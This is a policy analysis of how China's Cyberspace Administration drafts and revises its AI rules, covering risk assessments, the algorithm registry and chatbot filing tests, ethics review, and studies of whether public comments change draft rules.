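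People who accept the CAC's aims can still tell it things it doesn't know. The Wall Street Journal reported that when CAC officials met ByteDance to discuss its algorithm registry filings, they understood so little of the technical detail that the company's staff resorted to metaphors. An agency in that position needs outside help even to carry out its own policy. Many of its advisers come from institutes under other ministries, so they may also have different priorities from the CAC's.

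Advisers bring in foreign ideas too. Early Chinese state media articles about deepfakes nearly all cited American research. Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the debates over the European Union's AI Act before China wrote its own rules, but the Act took too long.

The idea for the algorithm registry may have come partly from the United States. Sheehan reports that during the CAC's consultations on the algorithm rule, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by its agencies. Both systems publish a basic description of what an algorithm does and sometimes of the data behind it. New York's directory helps residents monitor their government, while China's registry covers private companies and the CAC keeps much of the information to itself.

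The idea for the algorithm registry may also have come from within China. The legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether Baidu had manipulated its results for money. The CAC had also created a registry for blockchain services in 2019, so it might have come up with one for algorithms on its own.

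In these cases, advisers seem to have influenced how the CAC pursued its aims more than the aims themselves. Even on practical questions, private advice did not always prevent mistakes, such as the unworkable accuracy duty in the CAC's draft rule on generative AI. Either the CAC did not ask the right people before publishing the draft, or it did not listen to them until others made the same point in public.

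## Does anyone assess the risks of a rule before it is adopted?

The Rules Procedure does not require the CAC to study what harm a new AI rule might do, and it is unclear whether the agency did so for its three main rules. Those rules require companies to assess their own services. Writers in English call both kinds of study "risk", "safety" or "security" assessments, so readers can easily mistake a company's assessment of its service for a government assessment of the rule.

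One example is the AI companion rule, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026 for chatbots that offer continuing emotional companionship. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a company must assess its service before launch and send the report to the provincial regulator. The report includes training data, the handling of users in extreme distress and the protection of minors.

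The same rule bans virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors. A decision risk assessment would cover the ban's possible effects, such as teenagers switching to foreign apps that Chinese regulators can't supervise. The company's report doesn't have to cover those effects, because it concerns the product. The rule's safety assessment requirement therefore doesn't show that the government weighed the effects of the ban.

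The two kinds of assessment also differ in who can refuse approval. Wang Guisong (2026), in *作为治理工具的风险评估*, a study mainly of environmental impact assessment, points out that an agency can stop a project by refusing to approve the developer's assessment. When an agency organises the assessment itself, there is no such approval stage. The CAC can delay a company's chatbot, but it would be judging its own work if it assessed its own draft rule.

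### How local governments assess their decisions

Decision risk assessment began as a way of avoiding protests. Lin (2019), in *社会稳定风险评估的法治批判与转型*, traces it to Suining, a city in Sichuan, where the restructuring of a cotton mill had caused trouble in 2003. In 2005 the city barred major projects from starting until they had been assessed and officials had dealt with any serious threat to stability. The central authorities circulated Suining's model in 2007 and issued national guidance in 2012. That August the national planning agency made risk assessment a condition for approving major investment projects.

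The method came from social impact assessment, which Western countries developed in the 1960s to study how projects affect communities. International lenders brought it to China in the 1990s, but it had little influence there until officials narrowed it to whether people would petition or protest. They did so because containing unrest was expensive and the lowest levels of government had to deal with anger over decisions made higher up.

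*New Requirements for Policy Making and Project Planning in China* (Yan 2015) lists the four criteria that assessors use: legitimacy, rationality, feasibility and the control of risk. Assessors then rate the risk as high, medium or low. Checking legitimacy looks like a second legality review, but the engineering consultancies that do much of the work aren't qualified to carry one out. According to Lin, they ended up surveying whether the public believed a decision was legal.

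The developer of a construction project handles much of its risk assessment. Rules from Chongqing's Development and Reform Commission (2012) required assessments for projects including those that displaced more than 500 people or had already caused large group petitions. The developer investigated the risks and commissioned the assessment, and the commission decided whether to approve the project. In a template from Fujian's Development and Reform Commission, the final risk rating takes into account the measures meant to reduce the risk. A project that would anger residents could therefore still get a low risk rating if the assessors believed those measures would work.

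The department that wants a policy usually organises the risk assessment itself or hires someone else to do it. Shanghai's emergency management bureau, for instance, commissioned a work safety research institute to assess a measure on checking whether companies had fixed the causes of industrial accidents. The institute held meetings and interviews, and consulted other departments, experts and the public. The bureau published the report on its website, so such reports can be made public.

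Hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee independence or quality. Zhong and Zhang (2023), in *重大决策社会稳定风险评估如何更加专业化？*, studied Jiangsu, which adopted social stability risk assessment early and had more than 500 member firms in its industry association by the end of 2021. Firms undercut one another on price and saved money by doing less fieldwork. One official complained that firms finished many assessments within a month, or even half a month, and that some people had come to regard assessment as a formality. When scholars proposed numerical standards, officials objected that assessors would aim for exactly the passing score.

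### How often does an assessment stop a decision?

Assessments have stopped or delayed many local decisions. *Public opposition defuses nuclear plans* (Qiu 2013) reports, from official sources, that Guangdong suspended 54 key policies and 36 large projects in 2011 after assessors found a high risk to stability. Zhong and Zhang cite figures showing that Jiangsu postponed or dropped 115 major decisions and projects that year and vetoed 27. Neither source gives the total number of assessments, so the share of decisions stopped or delayed can't be calculated from these figures. Jiangsu held 4,699 hearings as part of its assessments in 2011, which suggests that most decisions went ahead, although one decision could have had several hearings.

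Huai'an, a city in Jiangsu, completed 1,256 assessments between 2006 and 2012. Zhong and Zhang report that none of the projects that passed led to group or disruptive petitions. They don't say how many projects failed, and the record may partly reflect how officials counted. All these figures predate the Major Decisions Regulation.

Before the Major Decisions Regulation, any risk rating above "low" usually blocked a decision. Lin objected that this put the likelihood of trouble ahead of whether a decision was lawful and right. Residents could learn that threatening disorder was the best way to stop a project, and officials could use a high rating as an excuse to avoid a difficult duty. Lin wanted governments to be able to override the rating if they gave reasons. The regulation makes the result an "important basis" for the decision but lets the government judge whether it can control the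 risk, so a high rating no longer blocks a decision automatically.

An assessment can also change a project without stopping it. Lin describes a waste incinerator in Zhejiang whose backers met five conditions that residents had set for their support, and responded to 41 suggestions. That account came from an engineer at a provincial planning institute. In Wuxi, work on another incinerator restarted at the original site after an assessment, five years after it had stopped. Some of these assessments therefore served mainly to win consent for a project the government still wanted.

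Researchers know less about how good the assessments are. Zhong and Zhang summarise a study by Zhu Zhengwei and colleagues, who examined 270 reports from across China and found weaknesses in who did the assessing and what they covered. Li and Xi (2019), in *Social Stability Risk Assessment of Land Expropriation*, found little detailed empirical research on assessments of land seizures, one of the most common subjects.

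### Did the CAC assess its own AI rules?

Although the Major Decisions Regulation didn't apply, other instructions may have required the CAC to assess its AI rules. Lin quotes the State Council's 2013 working rules as calling for a stability assessment of matters that affect major public interests and could easily cause unrest. Zhong and Zhang report that more than 20 central ministries and commissions have set up their own assessment systems, but they don't say which ones. A 2021 central Party document on these assessments was still classified when they wrote, so outsiders couldn't check whether it covered rulemaking.

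The CAC published a list of deepfake dangers with its deep synthesis draft. The list gave reasons for having a rule, but it didn't cover the possible drawbacks of the rule's identity checks and labels, or whether they would burden honest users more than criminals.

The CAC may have studied such questions internally. If it did for generative AI, the people who did the study either missed the problem with the draft's accuracy duty or failed to persuade the drafters.

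A stability assessment might rate a badly designed AI rule as low-risk. Local assessors mostly look for people who will be angry enough to petition or protest, such as residents about to lose their homes. A start-up that abandons a chatbot because it can't meet the filing requirements is unlikely to do either. The algorithm rule's provisions on delivery work are an exception, since riders do strike.

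### What companies tell the CAC

In April 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a law firm's guide to China's AI rules, still listed the algorithm rule's duties to file with the registry and carry out a security assessment.

The public sees very little of what companies file. The CAC released the first 30 filings in August 2022, and most were a single page. Weibo, a social media platform, wrote that for its list of trending searches, it added up how much people searched for, discussed and shared each topic, then multiplied the sum by a measure of interaction. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, remark that an outsider could have guessed this.

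Sheehan and Du learned from the registry's user manual that companies must name each data set they used to train the algorithm, give its source, and state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information. Companies also upload a security self-assessment report, which stays private. The manual doesn't show how the CAC defines security or how thorough the report must be. Sheehan and Du found that companies did not appear to be handing over their code, although some observers had assumed they were.

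The CAC examines chatbots much more closely. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the filing process. They said the ordinary algorithm filing was largely a formality. For generative AI products open to the public, the authorities then asked for a second filing that included a self-assessment report, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also had to give officials accounts to test the model before launch.

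If officials didn't like the results, the company adjusted the model and tried again, sometimes for several rounds. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024, but it doesn't publish the names of those still waiting. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has described this process as registration, while Sheehan considers it closer to licensing, because officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view for public chatbots.

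The generative AI rule doesn't describe this testing. It mentions only the algorithm filing and a security assessment under "relevant state provisions". One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Anyone commenting on the rule's wording would have had little chance to discuss what became one of its heaviest burdens.

All the industry insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected the tests to focus on forbidden content. A model could pass them and still pose other dangers, such as helping with a cyberattack, unless officials also tested for those.

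### Ethics review of AI research

Newer measures apply before there is a product to file. On 20 March 2026, the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), trial measures on AI ethics review. They cover AI research and development in China that could pose ethical risks in areas such as human dignity, public order, health or the environment.

The head of a project must apply to the organisation's ethics committee, or to an outside review centre if there is no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithm, the data and the intended users, and includes an ethical risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members consider issues such as fairness, privacy and whether users can control the system and intervene in its operation. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes.

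Some projects then need a second review by experts from outside. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the list of projects to which this applies:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise the public or shape social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

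A provincial authority or central ministry assembles the experts, who have 30 days to check whether the committee's first opinion followed the rules and was reasonable. The committee then bases its final decision on their opinion, and normally checks on the project at least every six months. This process is closer to independent expert review than anything the CAC must arrange for its own rules, although the experts judge a company's project rather than a government decision.

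A large exception lets a project skip the second review if it already falls under filing or approval requirements for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and those requirements include compliance with ethics. The industry ministry explains this as a way to reduce companies' work. The exception could remove many of the systems that influence public opinion from the list, since these are the ones that must file with the CAC. If the CAC's tests do concentrate on forbidden content, outside experts might never review such a system for problems like emotional manipulation, though the committee would still do its own review.

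The system is too new to judge by its results. The ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported.

### Do the filings inform the next rule?

Regulators could use companies' filings to write better rules. Sheehan and Du argue that before the registry existed, officials "didn't know what they didn't know", and that even a basic picture of the main algorithms would help them decide what to ask for next. Sheehan and Du compare this with China's early internet controls, which looked clumsy until officials understood the industry better.

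The registry can have influenced the three main rules only to a limited extent, because of when they were drafted. The CAC published its deep synthesis draft in January 2022, before the algorithm rule took effect and companies had to file, though filings could have influenced the final text that November. When it published the generative AI draft in April 2023, the CAC had a year of filings, but they mostly covered older kinds of algorithm, so it would have learned little from them about why chatbots produce false information.

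There is better evidence that the number of filings influenced how the CAC ran the process. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering whether to reserve the more thorough filing for high-risk models. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models, reduce companies' costs and develop standards for classifying services. The CAC had already relaxed its security assessments for data exports that spring, partly because of a similar backlog. In both cases the pressure came from the workload, which officials would have noticed even if they learned nothing from the reports.

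Companies' self-assessments are private, so outsiders can't compare them with the next draft rule. Companies also have a reason to play down problems, because a self-assessment could delay their product. A filing describes a service, so it may contain little about what complying with the rule costs or whether the rule works.

Newer filings must include more useful information. According to Latham & Watkins, companies covered by the AI companion rule must report how many people use a service, for how long and at what ages, and provincial regulators review the reports every year. Officials could use those figures to see whether the limits on minors are working. The ethics measures require organisations to submit annual reports on their committees and high-risk projects, and the science ministry shares these reports with other departments. The agencies can also change the list of projects that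 need a second review, but the measures don't require them to base those changes on the reports or to publish what they learn.

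## How much does public comment change Chinese policy, as far as it can be measured?

Chinese agencies sometimes revise a draft heavily after a comment period, but researchers can rarely show that the comments were the reason. The best evidence on the CAC is Brussee's comparison of its drafts with its final texts, which found more rewriting where the CAC probably had weak preferences and where more agencies signed, but little sign that public controversy made a difference. The strongest evidence that comments can change a national policy comes from a health care reform in 2008.

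### Which documents Brussee compared

Brussee collected the departmental rules and normative documents that the CAC issued from 2014 to 2023, along with administrative regulations it drafted for the State Council. The collection contained 49 final documents and 33 drafts. Eight drafts had no final version yet, which left 25 pairs of drafts and final versions to compare, including those for the three main AI rules.

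Earlier research suggested several reasons the CAC might change a draft. The political scientist Dimitar Gueorguiev had argued that authoritarian governments invite comments on subjects where they can be flexible, so Brussee expected more change where the CAC had no strong view of its own. Other researchers had found that Chinese authorities hold more public hearings on subjects that cause social conflict, which suggested that drafts on controversial subjects might also change more. Drafts on new technologies might change more as well, because the CAC would still be learning about them. Brussee expected the number of agencies involved to matter little, because the literature described the CAC as much more powerful than the others.

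The CAC doesn't publish its preferences or the comments it receives, so Brussee had to estimate how strong its views were and how much public controversy there was. Brussee sorted the documents into six topics and rated each one. For example, AI got a "moderate" rating for policy preference because the CAC's concern for security competes with economic and geopolitical interests. The last column of the table shows which topics changed more between draft and final text.

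| Topic | Strength of the CAC's preferences | Public controversy | Change after the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection, including personal information and minors | Low | High | More |
| AI and algorithms | Moderate | High | More |
| Data exports | Moderate | Low | More |
| Online content | High | High | Less |
| Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | High | Low | Less |
| The CAC's own administration | High | Low | Less |

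Brussee classed eight of the 25 documents as covering something new, including all three AI rules and the rule on blockchain services. Brussee measured other agencies' involvement by counting the signatories of each final text. Administrative regulations never have co-issuing agencies, so Brussee treated each as if it had five.

### How the similarity scores work

Brussee used two standard measures of how similar two texts are. Both run from 0, when the texts have no words in common, to 1.

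Jaccard similarity compares the distinct words in each text, however often they occur. It is the number of words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Cosine similarity also takes account of how often each word occurs. It treats each text as a list of word counts, where *a* is a word's count in the draft and *b* its count in the final text:

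cosine = Σ*ab* / (√Σ*a*² × √Σ*b*²)

For example, the accuracy duty in the draft generative AI rule, reduced to its main words in English, is {providers, ensure, content, true, accurate}. In the final text it is {providers, take, effective, measures, improve, content, accuracy}. The two versions share only "providers" and "content" out of ten distinct words, so the Jaccard similarity is 2/10, or 0.2. Each word occurs once, so the cosine similarity is 2/(√5 × √7) = 2/√35, or about 0.34. Both measures miss the connection between "accurate" and "accuracy" because they treat them as unrelated words.

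In a longer text, cosine similarity can stay close to 1 even when a whole new clause is added, because frequently repeated words outweigh the new ones. Suppose a draft consists of "provider" and "label", ten times each, and the final text adds eight new words, once each. The Jaccard similarity is again 0.2, but the cosine similarity is about 0.98.

Neither score measures how much a change matters. A draft might require a security assessment of every "generative AI service", and the final text might require one only of every "public generative AI service". If the word "public" already appeared elsewhere in the draft, the Jaccard similarity would still be exactly 1, but a company that uses AI only internally would no longer need an assessment. A page of new text encouraging innovation would lower both scores even if it gave nobody a right or a duty. The final generative AI rule has similar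 articles on chips, computing power and public data, so its low score partly reflects text with little legal effect.

The scores also don't show who gained from a change. The CAC could rewrite a draft to satisfy companies or the police, or to add new controls, and the similarity score might be the same each time.

### What Brussee found

Drafts changed less on subjects where the CAC had strong preferences. The median Jaccard similarity between draft and final text was 0.53 where its preferences were weak and 0.78 where they were strong. If the two texts had equally large vocabularies, a score of 0.53 would mean that about three in ten of the draft's distinct words had disappeared, and 0.78 would mean about one in eight. The cosine scores showed the same pattern. One of the paper's subheadings states that stronger preferences bring more change, but this must be a slip because the data and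 the paper's conclusion both contradict it.

Documents with more issuing agencies also tended to change more. The correlation between the number of agencies and similarity was -0.25 on the Jaccard measure and -0.38 on the cosine measure, where -1 is a perfect negative relationship and 0 is none. Brussee had expected only a limited effect and concluded that other agencies still constrain the CAC more than earlier writers had thought.

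Overall, public controversy made no clear difference to how much rules changed, but the results varied by topic. Online content and consumer protection are both controversial, yet rules changed little on the first and a lot on the second. Brussee's explanation is that people direct anger about censorship at the state, but direct anger about the misuse of personal data mostly at companies. The CAC can respond to complaints about companies without giving up any of its own control.

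Documents on new subjects changed about as much as the others. The amount the generative AI rule changed was therefore unusual for a document on a new subject, if the rule counts as one. Brussee points out that it relied heavily on methods from the two earlier AI rules.

The CAC's normative documents changed about as much as its departmental rules, although the legal requirements for normative documents are looser. Brussee also found no sign that consultation had become more meaningful since 2019, when the CAC began to seek comments systematically. Both results suggest that stricter or more frequent consultation doesn't by itself lead the CAC to revise more.

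### Problems with drawing conclusions from 25 documents

Brussee presents the study as a way to develop theories, because 25 pairs are too few to establish causation. In a sample this small, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to be statistically significant, and neither of the study's two correlations does. The number of signatories accounts for about 6% of the variation in the Jaccard scores and 14% in the cosine scores.

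The relationship looks much stronger when Brussee removes one document, the Cybersecurity Review Measures of 2022. Thirteen agencies issued it, but it barely changed, possibly because it was closely tied to national security. That explanation is reasonable, but removing a document after seeing that it doesn't fit makes the remaining pattern less convincing. The document may also show that involving many agencies makes little difference when the leadership has already decided what it wants.

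The result on policy preferences has a different weakness. Consumer protection is the only topic that Brussee rated low, so the median of 0.53 describes that topic alone. Its documents may have changed for another reason, such as new legislation on personal information or better organised companies. Addressing this problem would take several unrelated topics on which the CAC had weak views, since more documents on consumer protection would not solve it.

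Brussee also rated the topics alone, after noticing how much the generative AI rule had changed. A second rater who didn't know the results might have put AI in the "high" group, given how much the CAC worries about chatbots' political content. With so few documents, moving one topic could noticeably change the comparison.

It is hard to tell cause from effect by counting the signatories of the final text. An agency may sign because it took part in the negotiations and asked for changes, or because a revision added something in its field and the CAC needed its signature. The market regulator may have signed the algorithm rule for either reason, since the final text added an article on competition. A count of the agencies involved before the draft came out would be more informative, but the CAC doesn't publish one.

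Brussee's assumption of five signatories for State Council regulations may also affect the result. These regulations changed more than the other documents, so giving them a high number strengthens the link between signatories and change. Brussee had a sensible reason for the choice, since such regulations involve several departments, but nothing in the texts supports five specifically.

Above all, the scores measure everything that happened between the draft and the final text, including private bargaining and legal corrections. They also lack a comparison group of drafts that went through the same internal process without public comment, so nobody knows how much the CAC would have rewritten anyway.

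The method could also miss some of the influence of comments, because the 25 pairs don't include the eight unfinished drafts. If criticism led the CAC to abandon any of those drafts, the public would have had the largest possible effect on them.

### Do Chinese agencies respond to comments?

Another measure of influence is what agencies tell the public about the comments they received. Balla, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Notice the Comment?*, examined the websites of 26 central ministries and 32 provincial and city governments. The CAC was not among them. Only 16 of the 58 published both their responses and the comments, in full or in summary. Two of the 16 were central bodies, the Ministry of Transport and the People's Bank of China.

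The websites of these 16 bodies listed 1,233 consultations from 2004 to 2020. The agencies published a response in 599 cases, or 49%. In the rest, they didn't disclose whether anyone had commented.

An official response to public comments may contain little detail. In its response on a draft rule about river traffic, the Ministry of Transport reported that it had received 221 comments and planned to adopt 53 and reject 167. It named the main subjects but gave no reasons for its decisions. The CAC disclosed even less about the comments on its three main AI rules.

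Most consultations attract very few comments. Of the 591 for which Balla and colleagues had comment counts, more than half received seven or fewer, including 96 that received none, and only four received more than 1,000. The comments were also short, averaging 94 Chinese characters in a sample of 653, and only 8% of that sample mentioned the writer's professional expertise or personal experience. A detailed submission from a company or a law professor would stand out among these.

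Agencies looked fairly receptive when they responded to a set of comments as a whole. Of the 382 such responses that took a position, 72% agreed with most or all of the comments. Seven local governments published replies to individual comments, and these were less favourable. Of the comments on which they took a position, the governments agreed with 40%, disagreed with 49% and partly agreed with the rest. The two results are compatible because the 72% figure gives each consultation equal weight, whether it received one comment or a hundred.

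Agencies wrote longer replies to critical comments than to favourable ones and were more likely to give reasons, but they agreed with the critical comments less often. Comments that recommended a specific change received shorter replies and less agreement than other comments. This is some evidence against the idea that officials consult mainly to collect practical suggestions, though vague comments may be easier to agree with than precise ones.

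The two central bodies took about 42 days longer to respond than the local governments, wrote about 626 characters less and agreed less often. The published version of *Notice the comment?* (Balla, Wan and colleagues, 2025) calls central ministries "relatively unresponsive". The comparison covers only two, so it is weak evidence about any other ministry. But these two were among the most open, and most ministries published too little to be included.

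Balla and colleagues did not compare drafts with final texts. They warn that a response could be "window dressing", because an agency can agree with a comment and then leave the draft unchanged. An agency can also change a draft without explaining why, as the CAC did when it rewrote the generative AI rule.

### More drafts, but little more feedback

Balla and Xie (2021), in *Diffusion or Abandonment?*, examined the websites of 24 ministries and 31 provincial-level governments in 2014 and again in 2021 to see whether the practice of inviting comments had lasted. There was reason to expect a decline, because Chinese officials often drop a predecessor's reforms to make a name for themselves, and Xi Jinping had tightened political control in the meantime.

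Instead, the number of bodies that invited comments on drafts rose from 36 to 48 out of 55, and the average among those bodies rose from 0.79 to 2.05 consultations a month. All of them published the draft or, in a few cases, a summary of it.

By contrast, two central bodies in politically sensitive fields, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Ethnic Affairs Commission, had comment pages in 2014 but not in 2021. The ministry later signed all three main AI rules, which it would help enforce. The public could comment on those rules only because the CAC ran the consultations.

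Agencies made much less progress in publishing what commenters had written. Among the bodies that invited comments in both years, the number disclosing the content of comments rose from four to 12 for provinces and stayed at three for ministries. The Major Decisions Regulation requires only local governments to explain how they used comments, which may have contributed to this difference. However, Balla and Xie did not test this, and provinces were often ahead of ministries on other reforms.

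The published version, *The Durability of Governance Reform* (2023), concludes that the practice has lasted but may bring no more than "a veneer of transparency". Even when an audit of agencies' websites shows that they follow the procedure, it can't show whether officials read the comments.

### Evidence from individual policies

The 2008 health care reform is the best-documented case of public comments changing a national policy. The government published a plan, collected 27,899 comments online, and then issued a revised version. For *Authoritarian responsiveness* (2019), Yoel Kornreich analyzed a random 2% sample, about 560 comments, and found that they helped explain the revisions even after accounting for media coverage and the ministries' preferences. According to Balla and colleagues, the government was more likely to change a provision when more comments asked for the change.

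This is much stronger evidence than the match between comments and revisions in the generative AI case because it accounts for the ministries' preferences, although ministries may also have had preferences they never made public.

The government listened most to the people who would have to carry out the reform. Kornreich's 2019 dissertation, *The politics of consultative authoritarianism*, attributes this to a desire for smooth implementation. AI companies are in a somewhat similar position, because the CAC depends on them to apply its rules to each service. It would make sense for the CAC to take their practical objections more seriously than a user's complaint about privacy, and it broadly did so when it revised the generative AI draft.

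The dissertation also compares how officials consulted experts on health care and on an education reform in 2010. It argues that officials usually recruit advisers who agree with one another. But when ministries are in serious conflict, those that feel weak try to bring in more experts, and the range of opinion widens. Like Brussee's result on signatories, this suggests that outsiders gain influence when the government is divided.

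Jinting Deng and Pinxin Liu (2017) were more sceptical, concluding that little room for revision remains once the public sees a draft. Brussee describes their study of how China drafted its Cybersecurity Law and E-Commerce Law. The drafters of the Cybersecurity Law considered few opposing views, partly because the Party's leaders regarded its basic principles as non-negotiable. Companies had much more success with the E-Commerce Law. They sent reports directly to the leadership, won its support and saw their own practices written into the draft.

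Their account of the E-Commerce Law also reveals a gap in Brussee's method. If companies get what they want before a draft is published, the draft will already reflect their views and may change little afterwards. A high similarity score could then mean that some outsiders had a great deal of influence, but only those with access to the leadership.

Foreign companies reported some success in influencing the Foreign Investment Law, which took effect in 2020. Barry's *Rulemaking in China*, an article for the US-China Business Council, reports that the draft drew 1,399 submissions from 391 people and organisations. The council's Anna Ashton said that the drafters didn't use foreign groups' wording but included "the spirit of what was proposed". The law also bans regulators from disclosing trade secrets, a provision Barry attributes to external pressure.

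The council has an interest in showing its members that its lobbying works. The US government was also pressing China on forced technology transfer in trade talks at the time, so the drafters may have been responding to that pressure more than to the comments. But Ashton's remark is still useful for tracing a comment's influence, because a search for commenters' exact wording in the final text would have missed these concessions.

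Teets (2024) counts written comments as one of four commonly used channels for influencing policy. They are probably not the best one for people with good connections. One person writes each comment and only the receiving officials see it, so commenters can't debate with one another or build on each other's arguments. Research suggests that officials may notice when many people make the same point. Many people could have done so in the nearly 28,000 comments on health care, but this is much harder when there are only seven comments.

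### Public opinion and compliance

A government may benefit from asking for comments even if they change nothing. Rory Truex tested this in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017) with a survey experiment that showed a random subset of Chinese internet users the national legislature's online pages for public participation. Users who saw the pages were more satisfied with the government and thought it more responsive, but only if they were less educated and politically excluded.

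Truex chose at random who saw the pages, so the difference in opinion almost certainly came from seeing them. But the experiment tested exposure to a channel for comments, and people may feel differently after using one. Brussee cites research in which citizens became disenchanted after taking part in online consultations. Both findings can be true if people like the idea of being asked but are disappointed when nobody answers. The people most likely to comment on an AI rule, such as lawyers, academics and company staff, are also mostly well educated, and seeing the pages did not improve the opinions of well-educated people in Truex's experiment.

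Consultation may also make policies work better. In *China's Governance Puzzle*, Stromseth, Malesky and Gueorguiev (2017) compared provinces over time and found that more public participation was associated with better compliance and fewer disputes over labour and the environment. They argue that such reforms have real effects, and that participation can both improve government and strengthen one-party rule.

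Provinces that consult more may also have more capable officials or richer economies, either of which could improve compliance on its own. Stromseth and colleagues add that the benefits of consultation depend on active media and a robust civil society. People can also see the results of labour and environmental policy at work or in their neighbourhood. It is uncertain whether consultation would have the same benefits for a national rule on algorithms, because most users can't tell whether a company is complying.

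### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In its consultation on generative AI, for example, the CAC did not answer its commenters, but the changes to the text were among the largest that have followed any of its consultations. Truex measured neither responses to commenters nor changes to the text. Stromseth and colleagues found better compliance, but this could have come from people knowing more about a policy, even if officials had ignored their comments.

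Researchers disagree more directly about whether a published draft can still change. Deng and Liu thought there was little room for change, while Kornreich and Brussee both found substantial revisions. The subject of the draft seems to explain part of the disagreement. The leadership had firm views on the principles of the Cybersecurity Law, and Brussee would expect little change in such a case. Health care was technically complicated, and earlier research cited by Brussee found that agencies used consultation on it to break a deadlock among themselves.

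Public comment can still matter under Xi Jinping, even though he has centralised power. The health care consultation took place earlier, under Hu Jintao, but all of Brussee's documents date from Xi's rule, and some of them changed a great deal. The leadership may now have firm views on more subjects, however. Brussee suggests that as national security becomes a higher priority, there will be fewer open questions for comments to influence.

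Researchers have also tended to study famous cases. The health care reform drew thousands of times as many comments as a typical consultation, and the government had political reasons to show that it was listening. Kornreich's result shows that comments can affect a central policy in China, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. The broader surveys cover many ordinary consultations but don't measure whether the policy changed. Nobody has yet matched comments to revisions across many consultations.

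Brussee's data end in 2023, but one newer rule outside AI partly fits the pattern. In June 2026 the CAC issued a rule on data security risk assessments together with the industry and public security ministries. It had previously issued rules of this kind alone. Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* found that the final text eased the burden on business on almost every contested point compared with the December 2025 draft, while strengthening official supervision. Several agencies signed the rule and its text changed, as Brussee's results would suggest, but the cause of the changes is no clearer than it was for the AI rules.

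## Did the later rules on AI labels and AI companions change in the same way?

They did not. The rule on labelling AI-generated content hardly changed between its September 2024 draft and its March 2025 final text. The AI companion rule changed a great deal between its December 2025 draft and its April 2026 final text, which covers far fewer services and drops several duties on companies, but bans virtual partners for minors.

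Brussee's main findings are that a draft changes more when more agencies sign the final text and when the CAC has weaker views on the subject. The study's data end in 2023, so these two rules offer a small test of those findings. The CAC published both drafts alone and issued the final texts with other agencies, as it had with the three main rules.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Earlier AI rules already required companies to label synthetic content, and the labelling rule specifies how. An explicit label is something people can see or hear, such as text on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label is stored in a file's metadata, the descriptive information saved with the file. It records that AI made the content, which company's service produced it, and a reference number.

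When someone uploads a video, the platform checks its metadata for an implicit label. If the label shows that AI made the video, the platform must tell viewers so next to the video. If there is no implicit label but the uploader declares that AI made the video, the notice must say that the video may be AI-generated. If there is neither an implicit label nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI, it must tell viewers that it suspects the video is AI-generated.

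The CAC published the draft labeling rules on 14 September 2024 and took comments for 31 days. Conventus Law's description of the draft's two kinds of label and the platforms' three-way check uses nearly the same terms as the final text. *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy Trivium China, concluded that "very little has changed from the original draft".

The few known changes were not all in the same direction. *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the draft as penalizing violations that had severe consequences. The final text drops that condition and names the telecoms, police and broadcasting regulators as enforcers alongside the CAC. It also drops an explicit exemption for research and internal use, but this probably matters little because the rule applies only to providers that the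 earlier rules already cover.

Companies gained most from the later start date. The draft was due to take effect in 2024, but the final text gave companies until 1 September 2025, almost six months after its publication. The CAC explained that companies needed time to understand the requirements and build the necessary tools.

In its questions and answers on the final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China also presents one provision as a response to public concerns and industry needs. Users can ask a company for content without an explicit label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the company must keep records for at least six months. For example, a film studio could edit an unlabelled image and add the label before release. But the provision was already in the draft, according to both Conventus Law and CMS, so if companies did ask for it, they must have done so before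 the public consultation.

The CAC also seems to have done most of its work to limit costs before it published the draft. Both the draft and the final version encourage digital watermarks without requiring them, and both allow cheap methods such as a symbol in text or a rhythm in audio. The CAC reports that it consulted widely and ran several rounds of technical trials, but doesn't say when or with whom. Companies may therefore have had most of their influence before the draft came out, as with the E-Commerce Law.

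There is little public evidence of what commenters wanted. *China’s Action in Regulating AI-Generated Content*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports feedback that the European Union Chamber of Commerce collected from companies. The feedback was about the compulsory technical standard that the CAC drafted alongside the rule. The companies wanted to know how to label content that was only partly AI-generated, and how to decide whether content was definitely, possibly or only suspected to be AI-made. The final rule answers the second question, as the draft rule already did, but doesn't address the first.

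The labelling rule also has a lower legal rank than the three main AI rules. The CAC, the industry and public security ministries, and the National Radio and Television Administration issued it as a notice, and the CAC calls it a normative document. The rule still took 144 days from the close of comments to the date on the final text, nearly twice as long as the companion rule, which changed much more. Part of the delay may have come from the standard, which was open for comment until 13 November and came out with the final rule.

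### Why the CAC wrote a rule on AI companions

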